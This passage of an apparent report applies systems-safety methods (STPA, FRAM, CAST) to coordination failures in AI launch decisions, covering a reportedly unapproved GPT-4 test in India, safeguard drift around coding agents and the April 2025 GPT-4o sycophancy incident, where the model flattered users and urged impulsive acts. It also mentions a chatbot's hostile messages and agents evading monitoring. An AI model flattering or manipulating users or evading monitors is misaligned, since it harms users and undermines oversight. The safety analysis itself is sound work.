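In the third step of STPA, the analyst examines one control action at a time, but some hazards arise only from a combination of two decisions. Suppose the responsible ML team clears the image generator for schools because it expects the product team to retest the output filter on the final image model. The product team launches because it has the clearance. Each decision is reasonable given what that team expects of the other, but together they give children an image generator whose filter hasn't been retested on the final model.

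A careful analyst could find this with ordinary STPA by listing the launch as an unsafe control action and asking why the product team might think the filter was ready. But the procedure doesn't require the analyst to compare the two decisions. Two engineers who did their doctorates under Leveson at MIT have added steps that require this.

### Extending STPA to several controllers

Johnson published the first extension in 2017, in *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination*. Safety depends partly on how well interdependent decision-makers coordinate, and Johnson found that existing methods gave little guidance on examining this. STPA-Coordination adds steps for working out how poor coordination could lead to unsafe control, using four cases of flawed coordination and nine elements of coordination as prompts. Johnson tried it on plans to fly drones alongside other military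 and civil aircraft and found hazardous scenarios that the official hazard analysis had not identified.

*Integrating STPA-Coordination Into SysML Using RAAML* (Pennington, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) points out that coordination differs from communication. Two teams can exchange messages every day and still plan for different launch dates, and they can also coordinate without messages. *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) distinguishes controllers that send each other messages, controllers that only observe each other, and controllers that have to predict what the other will do. A product team that takes the responsible ML team's silence as consent is predicting what that team will do.

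The second extension, STPA-Teaming, comes from Kopeikin's *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (2024). The analyst lists combinations of control actions and identifies the contexts in which each would be hazardous. If *n* teams each make *m* yes-or-no decisions, there are 2^(*mn*) combinations, so five teams with three decisions each have 32,768. Kopeikin wrote an algorithm to keep the number manageable. An analyst working by hand can start with the decisions that affect the same hazard, and in a launch there may be only two or three of these.

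The analyst also compares the order in which actions start and end. For example, the responsible ML team might switch off an old filter on Monday because a new one is coming, but the product team does not switch on the new one until Wednesday. The product then has no filter for two days, even though both teams kept to their own schedules.

Frequent revisions can also make approvals come too late. Kopeikin and colleagues describe an operator who has to approve plans for a fleet of drones. The software revises the plan so often that the operator is always reviewing, and by the time the operator approves a plan, it no longer suits the mission. Similarly, if a responsible ML team needed two weeks for a review and the product team changed the model every week, the clearance would always apply to an old version.

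Kopeikin tested STPA-Teaming on crewed and uncrewed aircraft flying together and found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. That is encouraging, but both engineers were evaluating their own methods, and a second analysis of any system can benefit from the first. Their examples also come from aviation and the military, where roles are probably better defined than in most AI companies. The extra work is also considerable, with Pennington and colleagues reporting 54 hours to model a single case in engineering software. It therefore makes sense to reserve these methods for decisions that teams actually share.

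### Four faults of authority

Kopeikin's procedure covers four ways authority within a team can go wrong: gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches. The definitions below are for an AI launch.

A *gap* is a necessary decision that nobody has the authority to make. Suppose the responsible ML team approves image models and the security team approves connections to outside services. The product team connects an approved image model to an approved news search so that pupils can ask for pictures of current events. A harmless prompt can now bring in details of a massacre, but nobody has the authority to judge the combination of model and search.

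An *overlap* occurs when two controllers have authority over the same thing. For example, the responsible ML team might tighten a filter at ten o'clock because a teacher has reported a violent picture, and the product team might loosen it at eleven because other teachers cannot get pictures for a lesson on the First World War. Whoever acts last decides what the pupils see. Overlap can also add protection, such as when either team can stop a launch, but letting either team start one makes launches less safe.

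In a *transfer*, authority passes from one controller to another, and the problem lies in how or when it passes. A launch team might control the product until release and then hand it to a support team. If the launch team disbands on Friday and the support team expects to take over at a meeting on Monday, nobody is responsible for handling a serious fault on Saturday. The launch team could also make the opposite mistake and keep changing settings after the support team has taken charge.

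A *mismatch* is a difference between the authority a controller has and the authority somebody believes it has, or the authority it can exercise in practice. In April 2024, a Microsoft research group in Beijing published an AI model and withdrew it hours later. According to a report carried by Slashdot, the researchers said they had "accidentally missed" a safety test. Microsoft's policy required its safety board to approve every model before publication, but the researchers could evidently publish without that approval. An analyst can test for this kind of mismatch by attempting a mock release without clearance and seeing whether anything stops it.

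### When two teams share a launch decision

The table below shows the combinations for one launch. The product team has changed the image model in the school product, and the old filter threshold now lets some violent pictures through. "Proceed" means that the responsible ML team clears the launch or that the product team releases the product.

| | Product team proceeds | Product team holds |
|---|---|---|
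| **Responsible ML team proceeds** | Hazardous: the product launches with the fault, and each team may think the other has checked the filter | No pupil is exposed, but the clearance is wrong and the product team may rely on it later |
| **Responsible ML team holds** | Hazardous: the product launches despite the objection | No pupil is exposed, but each team may be waiting for the other to fix the filter |

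Both hazardous cells are in the same column. Safety currently depends entirely on the product team, and the responsible ML team's hold has no effect unless something enforces it. If the release software blocked publication without a clearance, the lower-left combination could not occur.

The upper-left combination could still occur, because there the responsible ML team has given its clearance. That team may have written "no objections" as advice, leaving the product team to decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable. The product team may have read this as the experts' decision that the product was safe. Each team then believes that the other decided the product was safe enough to launch, when neither did. The analyst can check for this by asking each team separately who made the decision.

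Context can change which choices in the table are hazardous. If the product is already in schools and the release would repair the filter, holding the release is hazardous. The product team may be waiting for clearance while the responsible ML team waits for a final version to test, and pupils go on seeing violent pictures. A rule that any doubt stops a release would make this worse. The analyst therefore needs one table for new releases and another for repairs.

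IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised. A cancelled release doesn't show who had the power to cancel it, so an analyst would still want to know whether Jain's group could have stopped the release if the product managers had disagreed.

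### The GPT-4 test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI have shared authority over launches through a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft (2023) stated that the companies set up the board's processes in 2021. Models that crossed agreed capability thresholds were to be reviewed before their first release or "downstream deployment", and Microsoft said that GPT-4 had gone through this review.

In June 2024, the New York Times published an account by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, of a test that had apparently bypassed the board. Microsoft had begun quietly testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and some OpenAI employees believed that it contained GPT-4, which was then unreleased. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft did not have the board's approval. He said the board learned of the test through reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then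 did nothing to stop a wider release.

Microsoft's spokesperson, Frank Shaw, disputed this, saying that the Indian tests had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor to the safety board had approved it.

Later reports mostly support Kokotajlo. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* says the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. The New Yorker gave a similar account in April 2026. *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, from the Indian news outlet Madhyamam, says Microsoft then confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. The article does not quote the confirmation, so it is unclear whether Microsoft also accepted that the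 test lacked approval.

Madhyamam adds that OpenAI had advised against the test. If so, one organisation wanted to wait and the other proceeded, as in the lower-left cell of the table. OpenAI's advice was only information, while the board's approval was supposed to be a constraint. The Tribune's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports a similar disagreement before the wider release, when Microsoft went ahead despite OpenAI's warnings about inaccurate and strange responses.

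There may also have been a mismatch of authority, because the board's power to review depended on which model Bing was using, and Shaw and the OpenAI employees disagreed about that. The two companies might also have disagreed about whether a limited test counted as a release. None of the published accounts establishes what the people who started the test believed.

Users, at least, gave feedback. Fortune (2023) reports that Gupta, a user in India, received hostile messages from an earlier version of the chatbot, known as Sydney, months before it unsettled a New York Times journalist. One message read, "You are alone and powerless." Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told the journalist that such behaviour would be "impossible to discover in the lab". Gupta had already encountered it in India, though Scott may be right about the lab. An investigator would want to know whether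 complaints like Gupta's reached anyone who could have delayed the wider release.

OpenAI's board of directors, a separate body that oversees the company, also lacked feedback. The New Yorker passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16* describes an employee asking director Tasha McCauley whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Chief executive Sam Altman had not mentioned it during many hours of briefings.

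The directors also reportedly had trouble learning what the joint board had approved. *OpenAI #12*, by thezvi, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Altman claimed the joint board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but that Helen Toner, another director, found it had approved only one. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* reports that Toner had asked for the documentation. An analyst should also ask for it, because a second-hand report of an approval can be wrong even when everyone repeats it in good faith.

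The direct harm from the Indian test may have been small. CryptoRank, reporting on testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, says the model itself posed no major risk. Campbell, a witness, was more concerned with having "good safety processes in place we know are being followed reliably".

The remedy depends on which model Bing was using, and accounts differ. If it was GPT-4, Microsoft could deploy a shared model without the shared board's approval, and the companies needed a way to make that approval binding. If it was another model, as Shaw said, the board's rules may not have applied to a chatbot that was sending hostile messages to the public. The companies would then have needed to review products for what they could do to users, as well as for which model they contained.

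### How work moves towards the limit of safety

Teams can agree on who decides what and still become less safe over time. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, explained why in 1997. He pictured everyday work as moving within three limits: a cost the organisation cannot afford, a workload its people cannot sustain, and the point at which the work stops being safe. Managers push the work away from high costs, and staff look for ways to reduce their effort. Both pressures tend to move the work towards the limit of safety. *The role of the STAMP model in the emergence of AI perils* (Chatzimichailidou, Dokas and Guo, 2024) applies this idea to AI.

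People notice rising costs and long hours every day, but work just inside the limit of safety can look the same as work well inside it. Suppose the responsible ML team tests every update to the school product with 3,000 prompts. In January it allows 1,500 for minor updates. By April it counts a new image model as a minor update, and by June a busy reviewer uses only 500 prompts. If the product fails on 1 prompt in 1,000, the chance that the test reveals no failure has risen from 5 per cent to 61 per cent. The team may have had no incidents only because none of the updates happened to contain a serious fault.

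Some of this movement is sensible, because a check that never finds anything may be wasting time that reviewers could spend on a more dangerous product. To tell sensible changes from unsafe ones, the team has to know roughly where the limit is, and Chatzimichailidou and colleagues doubt that anyone knows this for AI. An analyst can at least compare current practice with practice when someone last showed that the product met its safety requirements. In this example, the comparison would show that the June tests had shrunk to a sixth of their original size, even though no single change looked dramatic.

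### Ordinary variations that add up

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is a way of examining how normal differences in everyday work can combine to cause harm. The analyst describes each activity in up to six respects: what starts it, what it produces, what must be true beforehand, what it uses up, what regulates it, and how much time it has. The analyst then connects the activities, since what one produces may start or regulate another, and asks what would happen if several were at the edge of their acceptable range at once.

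For the school product, the product team's description of an update might leave out a small feature that adds captions to pictures. The responsible ML team might reuse last term's test prompts, which is normally fine. Teachers' reports might reach the developer once a week. Each of these may have happened before without harm. But if all three happen together and the captions contain threats, neither the description nor the test prompts will cover the captions, and a week could pass before anyone at the developer hears about the threats.

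Carlucci and colleagues applied FRAM to AI coding agents inside a developer, using the same kinds of public documents as for their map of a frontier company. In two of the patterns they identified, safeguards weaken without breaking.

Safeguards can all loosen under the same pressures. Staff grant exceptions to the rules on what agents may access, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and keep the same review requirements while the amount of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but staff make all of them because they want to work faster, are tired of false alarms and increasingly trust the agents. The safeguards then no longer make up for one another's weaknesses.

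Suppose three safeguards each miss 10 per cent of harmful code changes, independently of one another. All three will miss 1 harmful change in 1,000. If each loosens until it misses 20 per cent, all three will miss 8 in 1,000. If they also come to miss exactly the same changes, for example because the same exception applies to all three, the figure rises to 200 in 1,000. An analyst who checked each safeguard alone would see only the change from 10 to 20 per cent.

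In the other pattern, a company replaces its model but keeps safeguards designed for the old one. The agents' behaviour can change suddenly, while the monitoring is still set up to catch the old model's mistakes. This could happen if staff get access to a new model before testing is complete. Carlucci and colleagues would require the developer to detect this mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what they can handle. A quarterly review might catch gradual loosening, but a new model could run for weeks before the next review.

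Carlucci and colleagues inferred these patterns from public documents and did not observe them in any company. This is a serious limitation because FRAM is meant for studying work as people actually do it. They also used a language model to suggest candidate patterns, and discarded two that proved unrealistic or amounted to ordinary software quality problems. They assume that nobody is trying to defeat the safeguards, so their analysis would not cover an agent that deliberately evaded monitoring.

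A developer could test the first pattern with its own records. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the number and age of exceptions, the amount of agent-written code per reviewer, and the time between an alert and someone acting on it. If all of these worsened over the same months, that would be evidence of shared drift, especially if a sample of past reviews also showed that reviewers were missing more. For the second pattern, the developer could compare the date each model came into use with the date someone last recalibrated each safeguard.

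## Turning the findings into rules for launch

A loss scenario explains how harm could come about, but the analyst still has to turn it into rules that people can follow when the requirements are late. Rismani and colleagues leave this work outside their guideline. They note that such rules can be technical, institutional or regulatory, and that some limit the harm after an unsafe action has happened. One of their institutional examples is a protocol for communication between the model and product teams.

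The rules should take effect well before launch. Leveson and Thomas write that when safety work is only a final check, engineers find flaws too late to fix them, so people look for arguments that the flaws don't need fixing. When those arguments fail, the project resorts to expensive and weak remedies, such as expecting operators to notice the problem. A launch gate, a decision point that a product may pass only when stated conditions are met, therefore needs earlier gates to support it.

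### Writing a constraint that people can follow

In the school example, the responsible ML team may be unable to provide the filtering requirements before filtering starts. A second constraint covers this case by barring the product team, which receives the requirements, from starting to filter until it has requirements written for this product. The product team can always comply, because it only has to wait.

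Each constraint then needs an owner with the authority to enforce it, a trigger event that brings it into force, a statement of the evidence the owner must see, and a default that takes effect if that evidence hasn't arrived. The table applies this to four problems between the two teams, with illustrative details.

| Problem | Constraint and owner | Trigger | Evidence | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
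| Late requirements | The product manager must not let filtering start without requirements for this product | The engineers are ready to filter the data | The requirements, and the engineers' own summary of what they will remove | Filtering waits and the launch date moves |
| Stale threshold | A named member of the responsible ML team must retest the threshold before a changed product goes live | The image model, the filter or the intended users change | A test of the exact version that will go live | The last tested version stays in use |
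| Missing feedback | The product manager must not change the image model's limits without current results from the output classifier | Somebody proposes new limits | The rates of missed harmful pictures and blocked harmless ones, at most a week old | The current limits stay |
| A hold that nobody may order | The safety lead on duty must stop a launch when a test breaks a safety limit | A failed test or a credible report | One bad result to order the hold, and a successful retest to lift it | If the safety lead doesn't respond, the release software refuses to publish |

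The engineers' summary in the first row shows whether they understood the requirements, which a signature for receiving the document would not.

The stale threshold needs an owner who has the time and technical knowledge to change it. The trigger works best if it is automatic. For example, the release software can compare the image model's version with the version in the test record. Leveson and Thomas report that most companies already have a policy of checking every planned change for its effect on safety, but people often skip the check. They advise making somebody responsible for enforcing the policy and finding out why people skip the check. If it takes too long, the company may need to simplify it.

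Missing feedback is dangerous partly because it can be mistaken for a good result. Leveson and Thomas warn that a controller may assume a default value when feedback doesn't arrive. A dashboard might show zero unsafe pictures because the classifier found none, or because the data stopped arriving. It should therefore show the age of the last result, and show "no data" when none is arriving. If the product is already in schools, keeping the current limits is only a temporary answer. After a week without results, the product team might have to switch off realistic pictures until somebody restores the data.

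### When the safety input has not arrived by the date

Suppose the school product is due on 1 September and filtering should start 11 weeks before that, but the requirements arrive three weeks late. The company could have any of three rules for handling the delay.

| Rule | What happens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Launch by default | Filtering starts on time with the old filters for adults, and the product launches on 1 September | Pupils may see violent pictures |
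| Hold by default | Filtering waits for the requirements. The launch gate opens on 1 September because they have arrived by then, but the three weeks for repairs are gone | The company will find it hard to fix a fault that appears in the final tests |
| Move the date day for day | Filtering waits and the launch moves to 22 September | The company loses three weeks of sales and may break a promise to customers |

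Launching by default avoids delays and lets reviewers concentrate on dangerous products. But in the earlier queue example, with 3.6 requests a week and two weeks' notice, 45 per cent of products would launch without their requirements. The share would be highest when reviewers were busiest, and nobody would have to decide that the risk was acceptable. The rule makes sense when the missing input concerns a minor, reversible fault, such as a filter that refuses some harmless history prompts.

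Holding a launch by default ensures that somebody provides the input, but not that anyone has time to act on it. It also puts pressure on the reviewers. Under American drug regulation, drugs are held by default, and approvals still bunched before the deadlines. At an AI developer, a reviewer who hasn't finished may be the only remaining obstacle to a launch, and could sign the form in seconds without completing the review.

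A company can make careless approval harder by requiring evidence that only a real review would produce. For example, the reviewer might have to attach the test pictures that came closest to breaking the limit and explain why they were acceptable. A second reviewer can also recheck approvals at random. If each approval has a one in ten chance of being rechecked, someone who signs ten without reading them has a 65 per cent chance of having at least one rechecked.

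Holds can also delay repairs. Suppose pupils enter 20,000 prompts a day and 1 in 1,000 produces a violent picture. That is 20 violent pictures a day, or 350 while a repair waits two and a half weeks for review. Repairs therefore need a different default. An update that only makes the product more restrictive, or restores an earlier tested version, could go ahead after a short test unless somebody objects. The release software should check which settings the update changes, because a team in a hurry may call any update a repair.

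Delaying the launch by one day for each day the requirements are late protects the time for testing and repairs, and gives the product team a reason to ask early. In the queue example, requirements that miss their date are late by two and a half weeks on average. With two weeks' notice, the average delay across all launches would be about eight days. With almost six weeks' notice, it would be less than two days. The responsible ML team has less reason to hurry, because the launch it delays belongs to another team. The company should therefore record when the product team sent a complete request and when the requirements arrived, which also settles most arguments about who caused the delay.

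Some dates can't move, such as the start of a school term. The company can then reduce the scope of the launch, for example by leaving out realistic pictures or starting with a few schools, while keeping the tests for whatever remains.

When a missing input could let serious harm through, the safest choice is probably to hold the launch by default and move its date back one day for each day the input is late. This is a judgement about incentives, because the drug and software studies on deadlines did not compare these three rules. A developer should check it against its own launches.

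Executives will sometimes want an exception, such as temporary internal deployment before a full audit. The company should record who granted the exception, why, and when it ends. On that date, the software should withdraw the product unless somebody renews the exception. Without an end date, the product may stay in use indefinitely without passing the required checks, even if the company's policy is to hold launches by default.

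### Who may stop a launch

| Who | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Product lead | Knows the product and can act within minutes | Is responsible for the launch date and may not understand the hazard |
| Internal safety committee | Can weigh evidence from several teams | May meet too rarely, or have only the power to advise |
| Independent technical authority | Is not responsible for dates or revenue | Needs expert staff and can lose touch with daily work |
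| Outside evaluator | Has less to lose inside the company by reporting bad news | Depends on the company for access and perhaps for future contracts |
| Regulator | Can overrule executives and bind rival companies too | May learn of a problem late and know little about the product |

Leveson and Thomas recommend considering the model of SUBSAFE, the US Navy's safety programme for nuclear submarines. An independent technical authority sets the standards and decides which options are acceptable. The programme manager, who has to deliver the submarine, may choose only among those options. A third organisation checks compliance and has the same authority as the other two. Risk assessments must use what the programme calls "objective quality evidence", which excludes estimates that nobody can test or verify.

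For the school product, a technical authority might offer the product manager three options: launch without realistic pictures, launch to teachers only, or wait three weeks for a retest. The manager, who knows more about customers and costs, can choose any of the three. However close the launch date is, the manager can't choose to launch now and watch for complaints, because the authority didn't offer that option. The safety experts also don't have to argue about revenue, which they may know little about.

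A submarine programme has one customer and far fewer releases than a software company that updates its products every week. Three separate organisations would be excessive for a small developer, and even a large one could not send every minor update through them. Leveson and Thomas say that, at a minimum, technical decisions should be independent of budget and schedule decisions. A small company could meet this minimum by giving one experienced engineer the final say on a written list of safety limits, and having that engineer report to someone who is not responsible for the launch.

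Safety oversight can also be too independent. Leveson and Thomas warn against separating safety specialists from the engineers who design the product, and want independent oversight in addition to safety work within each team. A technical authority that sees the school product only in its final week would again discover problems late.

It makes sense to let more people order a hold than lift one. The product lead, the safety lead and an outside evaluator could each stop the launch, but only the technical authority could restart it, after seeing the retest. This makes unnecessary holds more likely, but a deadline for reviewing each hold, such as two working days, would limit the delay. If nobody reviews the hold in time, it should continue. The company should also rehearse a hold, since an engineer who has never seen one may not believe that ordering one is allowed.

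### What current rules require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first law in the United States on the safety of frontier AI. The Act requires a large developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. Because the developer must implement the framework as well as publish it, a difference between the published procedure and daily practice could be a legal problem as well as a safety problem.

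According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025), developers covered by the law must also post a report before they make a new frontier model available to others, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency services office, and report critical safety incidents. By default, the release waits until the developer has posted the report. But the developer's own staff write it, so they may feel the same pressure to finish the paperwork as a reviewer who hasn't read a form.

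The law also protects certain employees who report concerns. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) advises developers that they may have to change their employment agreements and internal reporting channels. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, late amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Contractors may well be the first to notice a problem, for example if they label the pictures used to train a filter. A developer can extend its own policy to cover them.

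The amendments also removed risk assessments of internal use from the public disclosure requirements. The state receives confidential summaries instead, so the public can't use them to check whether a safety team gave its views before employees began using a model.

Legal protection for people who report safety concerns doesn't ensure that anyone reads their reports. Leveson and Thomas find that people stop using a reporting system when nothing seems to come of their reports. They recommend a written policy on the rights of people who report, a prompt acknowledgement, and a later account of what the organisation did. Before a launch, that account has to come early enough to affect the decision. A suitable constraint is that a product may not launch until someone outside the product team has answered every safety concern about it in writing.

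In the European Union, the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI offers developers one way to meet their duties under the AI Act. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they may also comply by other means. The duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission's powers to enforce them were due to start a year later. These powers include requesting information and recalling models, though a recall can stop a model only after its release.

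The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) has developers create, implement and update a framework for managing systemic risks, the large-scale harms that the most capable models might cause. The Code treats evaluation as part of a model's whole life cycle and stresses continuous assessment of whether safeguards work, which supports the constraint on stale thresholds. However, the chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk, not for AI systems in general, so a developer shouldn't rely on it to govern the filter settings of one product. SB 53 has a similar limit. According to Skadden, the law's duties depend on whether a developer's models and revenue meet its definitions.

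Company frameworks may be more specific about who decides. OpenAI's, for example, gives the power to stop a launch to leadership, not the safety group. But the map Carlucci and colleagues drew from the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind still had unnamed roles.

An analyst can test any of these documents by checking whether each rule has an owner, trigger, evidence and default. For example, a rule that gives evaluators a minimum number of days should also state when the days begin. If they begin when the company finishes training, but the evaluators get access a week later, the company can comply even though the evaluators lose a week. The rule should also state what happens if the evaluators haven't finished when the days run out.

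### Waiting periods and government power to block a model

In late 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed legislation that would add time to AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines requirements for risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. The legislation would also limit how fast AI can improve itself. According to details quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities could not help improve future frontier models for an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

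The wait applies only to using the new model for research on its successors, where a fault might carry over into the next model before anyone noticed it. A company could still sell the model to ordinary customers, such as schools, on the first day of the wait, provided that it met the other rules.

Anthropic has said it will try a 14-day version on itself, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the period could grow. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly short. If AI needed six more generations of models to reach a critical level of capability, as Häggström assumes, the waits would total 84 days.

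The actual delay could be even smaller, because researchers can keep working with the previous model during each wait. Lifland, who forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, estimates that 14-day waits would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Waits of 60 to 90 days would postpone it by about two months, and would postpone the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are median results from a model with very wide uncertainty, in which the longer waits start in January 2027 and apply to every improvement, however small. Lifland supports the idea but wants longer waits, and would prefer an immediate pause in AI research and development followed by negotiations with China. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

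Under the same proposals, the government could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Bills before the US Congress would also let the government block a model, though none is law yet. Amodei wants a well-defined process to avoid arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland expects disputes anyway, because the science of risk assessment is still too weak to settle them, but prefers this to letting companies judge their own products. Any such law would have to specify whether a model is launched or held by default if the agency hasn't decided by the planned release date.

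Critics also question who is proposing the rules. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a response to Amodei's first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. It points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei's essay acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to serve themselves. Expensive testing could be easier for a rich company to afford than for a new competitor, but a waiting period might set the leader back most, since it has the strongest model to hold back. The accusation is a good reason to look closely at who sets the length of a wait and who can grant exceptions, but it doesn't show that waiting would fail to make AI safer.

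For coordination hazards, the proposals differ in whether they help teams inform one another or only give them more time.

| Proposal | Effect on time | Effect on communication inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment when training or internal use begins | Small, unless work has to wait for the assessment | Somebody has to gather information from several teams at a set moment |
| Outside testing | Adds the time that the tests take | May reveal a fault without showing which handover caused it |
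| Embedded evaluators | None unless they can order a hold | They can ask both teams what they sent and received |
| Waiting period | Adds 60 to 90 days before one kind of use | None unless the company must do specific work during the wait |
| Government power to block | Can delay a model indefinitely | Indirect, since executives have more reason to ask for evidence |

Embedded evaluators seem the most promising way to find a lost requirement, because part of their job would be to verify that a company's safety controls work as described. Anthropic has begun working with some. The evaluators would still need access to meetings and task lists as well as models, and a way to reach someone who can stop the work.

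A waiting period helps only if people use it. In the queue example, a team that requested a review on the first day of a 60-day wait would have a 97 per cent chance of getting it before the wait ended. If the team didn't request it until day 50, the chance would be less than half. A useful law or company policy would therefore require specific tasks during the wait, such as sending the evaluators the final model on the first day, and would extend the wait if they received it late.

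## Investigating an incident for failures of communication

Launch rules reduce the chance of harm, but some faulty products will still get through. Investigators can then use CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory), Leveson's method for analysing accidents, which is based on the same ideas as STPA and uses the same terms and kind of map. The main difference is that the analyst already knows the outcome, which makes the important decisions easier to find but harder to judge fairly.

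### The steps of CAST

The lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* demonstrate the method on Comair flight 5191, which crashed at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006 after taking off from the wrong runway. Paul Nelson, a Comair pilot and human factors expert, did the analysis.

The analyst first collects the facts: the loss, the hazard that led to it, the constraint that should have prevented the hazard, and the physical events. At Lexington, the hazard was an aircraft operating on the wrong runway. Nelson's analysis lists no physical failures. The aircraft worked, but the runway was too short for it.

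Next, the analyst maps the control structure as it was on the day of the incident, which may differ from the one in the manuals and any adopted later. The map starts with the aircraft and its crew. The analyst adds other controllers only if they help explain a failure of control already on the map. The Comair crew had an airport diagram that did not match the taxiways, which were under construction, so the map grew to include the chart's publisher, the airport, the airline and several federal offices.

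For each controller, the analyst then asks what it was responsible for, what it did that was unsafe, what it believed and why its choice seemed right at the time. The crew believed they were on runway 22. It was dark, the two runways looked very similar from where the aircraft stood, and the crew thought lights were out all over the airport, so an unlit runway did not surprise them. The airport had faxed a local notice to Comair, but Comair did not include it in the crew's flight papers. Comair relied on the airport's recorded broadcast to pass on such notices, but the broadcast did not include them all.

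Finally, the analyst looks for causes common to several controllers. The airport and two federal offices all believed that the system of notices told pilots what they needed to know. Retraining the crew would not have changed that belief. The office that oversaw the control tower had also given an instruction about staffing without making it official policy. It had said that separate people should handle the tower and the radar. The tower's managers took this as a preference, and one person was doing both jobs that night.

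*Accident Analysis and Hazard Analysis for Human and Organizational Factors* (Stringfellow, 2010) lists factors that can guide the search for common causes, including poorly assigned roles, late or missing feedback, and the assumption that an organisation can pursue one goal without affecting another. Comair, for example, believed that its bankruptcy and demands for large wage cuts had nothing to do with safety, but Nelson links the pilots' worries about money to a 40-second cockpit conversation at a time when the rules forbade it.

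CAST also suits losses that involve no machinery. In a 2025 master's thesis at MIT, Braden Brower used it to study suicide and substance abuse among sailors during the overhaul of an American aircraft carrier.

### Guarding against hindsight and blame

Once an investigator knows that a warning was correct, it is hard to imagine how anyone could have ignored it. The MIT slides advise assuming that nobody comes to work to do a bad job. Saying that someone "should have" checked the runway doesn't explain why they didn't. The investigator has to find out what goals the person was pursuing, what unwritten rules applied, what else needed their attention, and what they could see. For example, the Comair crew didn't have the fax that the airline had.

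To guard against hindsight bias, the analyst can record the date each controller learned each fact, since anything a controller learned after a decision cannot explain that decision. The analyst can also ask how the same evidence would have looked if nothing had gone wrong.

Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* warns against "root cause seduction", the belief that an accident has one cause and that removing it will prevent the next one. The belief is reassuring, especially when the supposed cause is a junior employee or a cheap part, because it implies that the organisation can fix the problem without changing how it is managed. CAST makes this mistake harder to make because investigators must ask the same questions about every controller in the control structure, including executives and regulators.

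These precautions reduce bias but cannot remove it. *The imperfections of accident analysis* (Hollnagel and Macleod, 2019) describes finding a cause as a social process that can never be completely free of bias. CAST also doesn't decide who should be punished, a question the MIT slides leave to the courts.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. It finished the release the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

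OpenAI published two explanations within days of each other. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback from users. It promised better training and more evaluations, but did not mention that some testers had been uneasy or that OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), included both facts. The software developer Simon Willison, who had found the first account "relatively thin", compared the second to a good report on a service outage in *2nd May 2025* (2025). An analyst with only the first account would probably have classed the incident as a training problem.

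Neither account identifies anyone who was harmed, so the losses to consider are damaged trust, distress, and the harm that could follow if someone acted on bad encouragement. The hazard was that ChatGPT reinforced harmful beliefs and impulses while people relied on it for advice, though neither account describes a malfunction.

OpenAI described its process without naming teams, so the table lists functions that one group may have shared. The last column is partly inference.

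| Function | Responsibility | Information at the time | Why the choice could seem right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the Model Spec, OpenAI's statement of how its models should behave | Define good behaviour | People at OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy | The Spec already discouraged it |
| Training the model | Choose what to reward | Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone | A thumbs-down from a user usually means that something went wrong |
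| Researching emotional reliance | Study how users come to depend on a model | Results from continuing research | The work was not yet part of the launch process |
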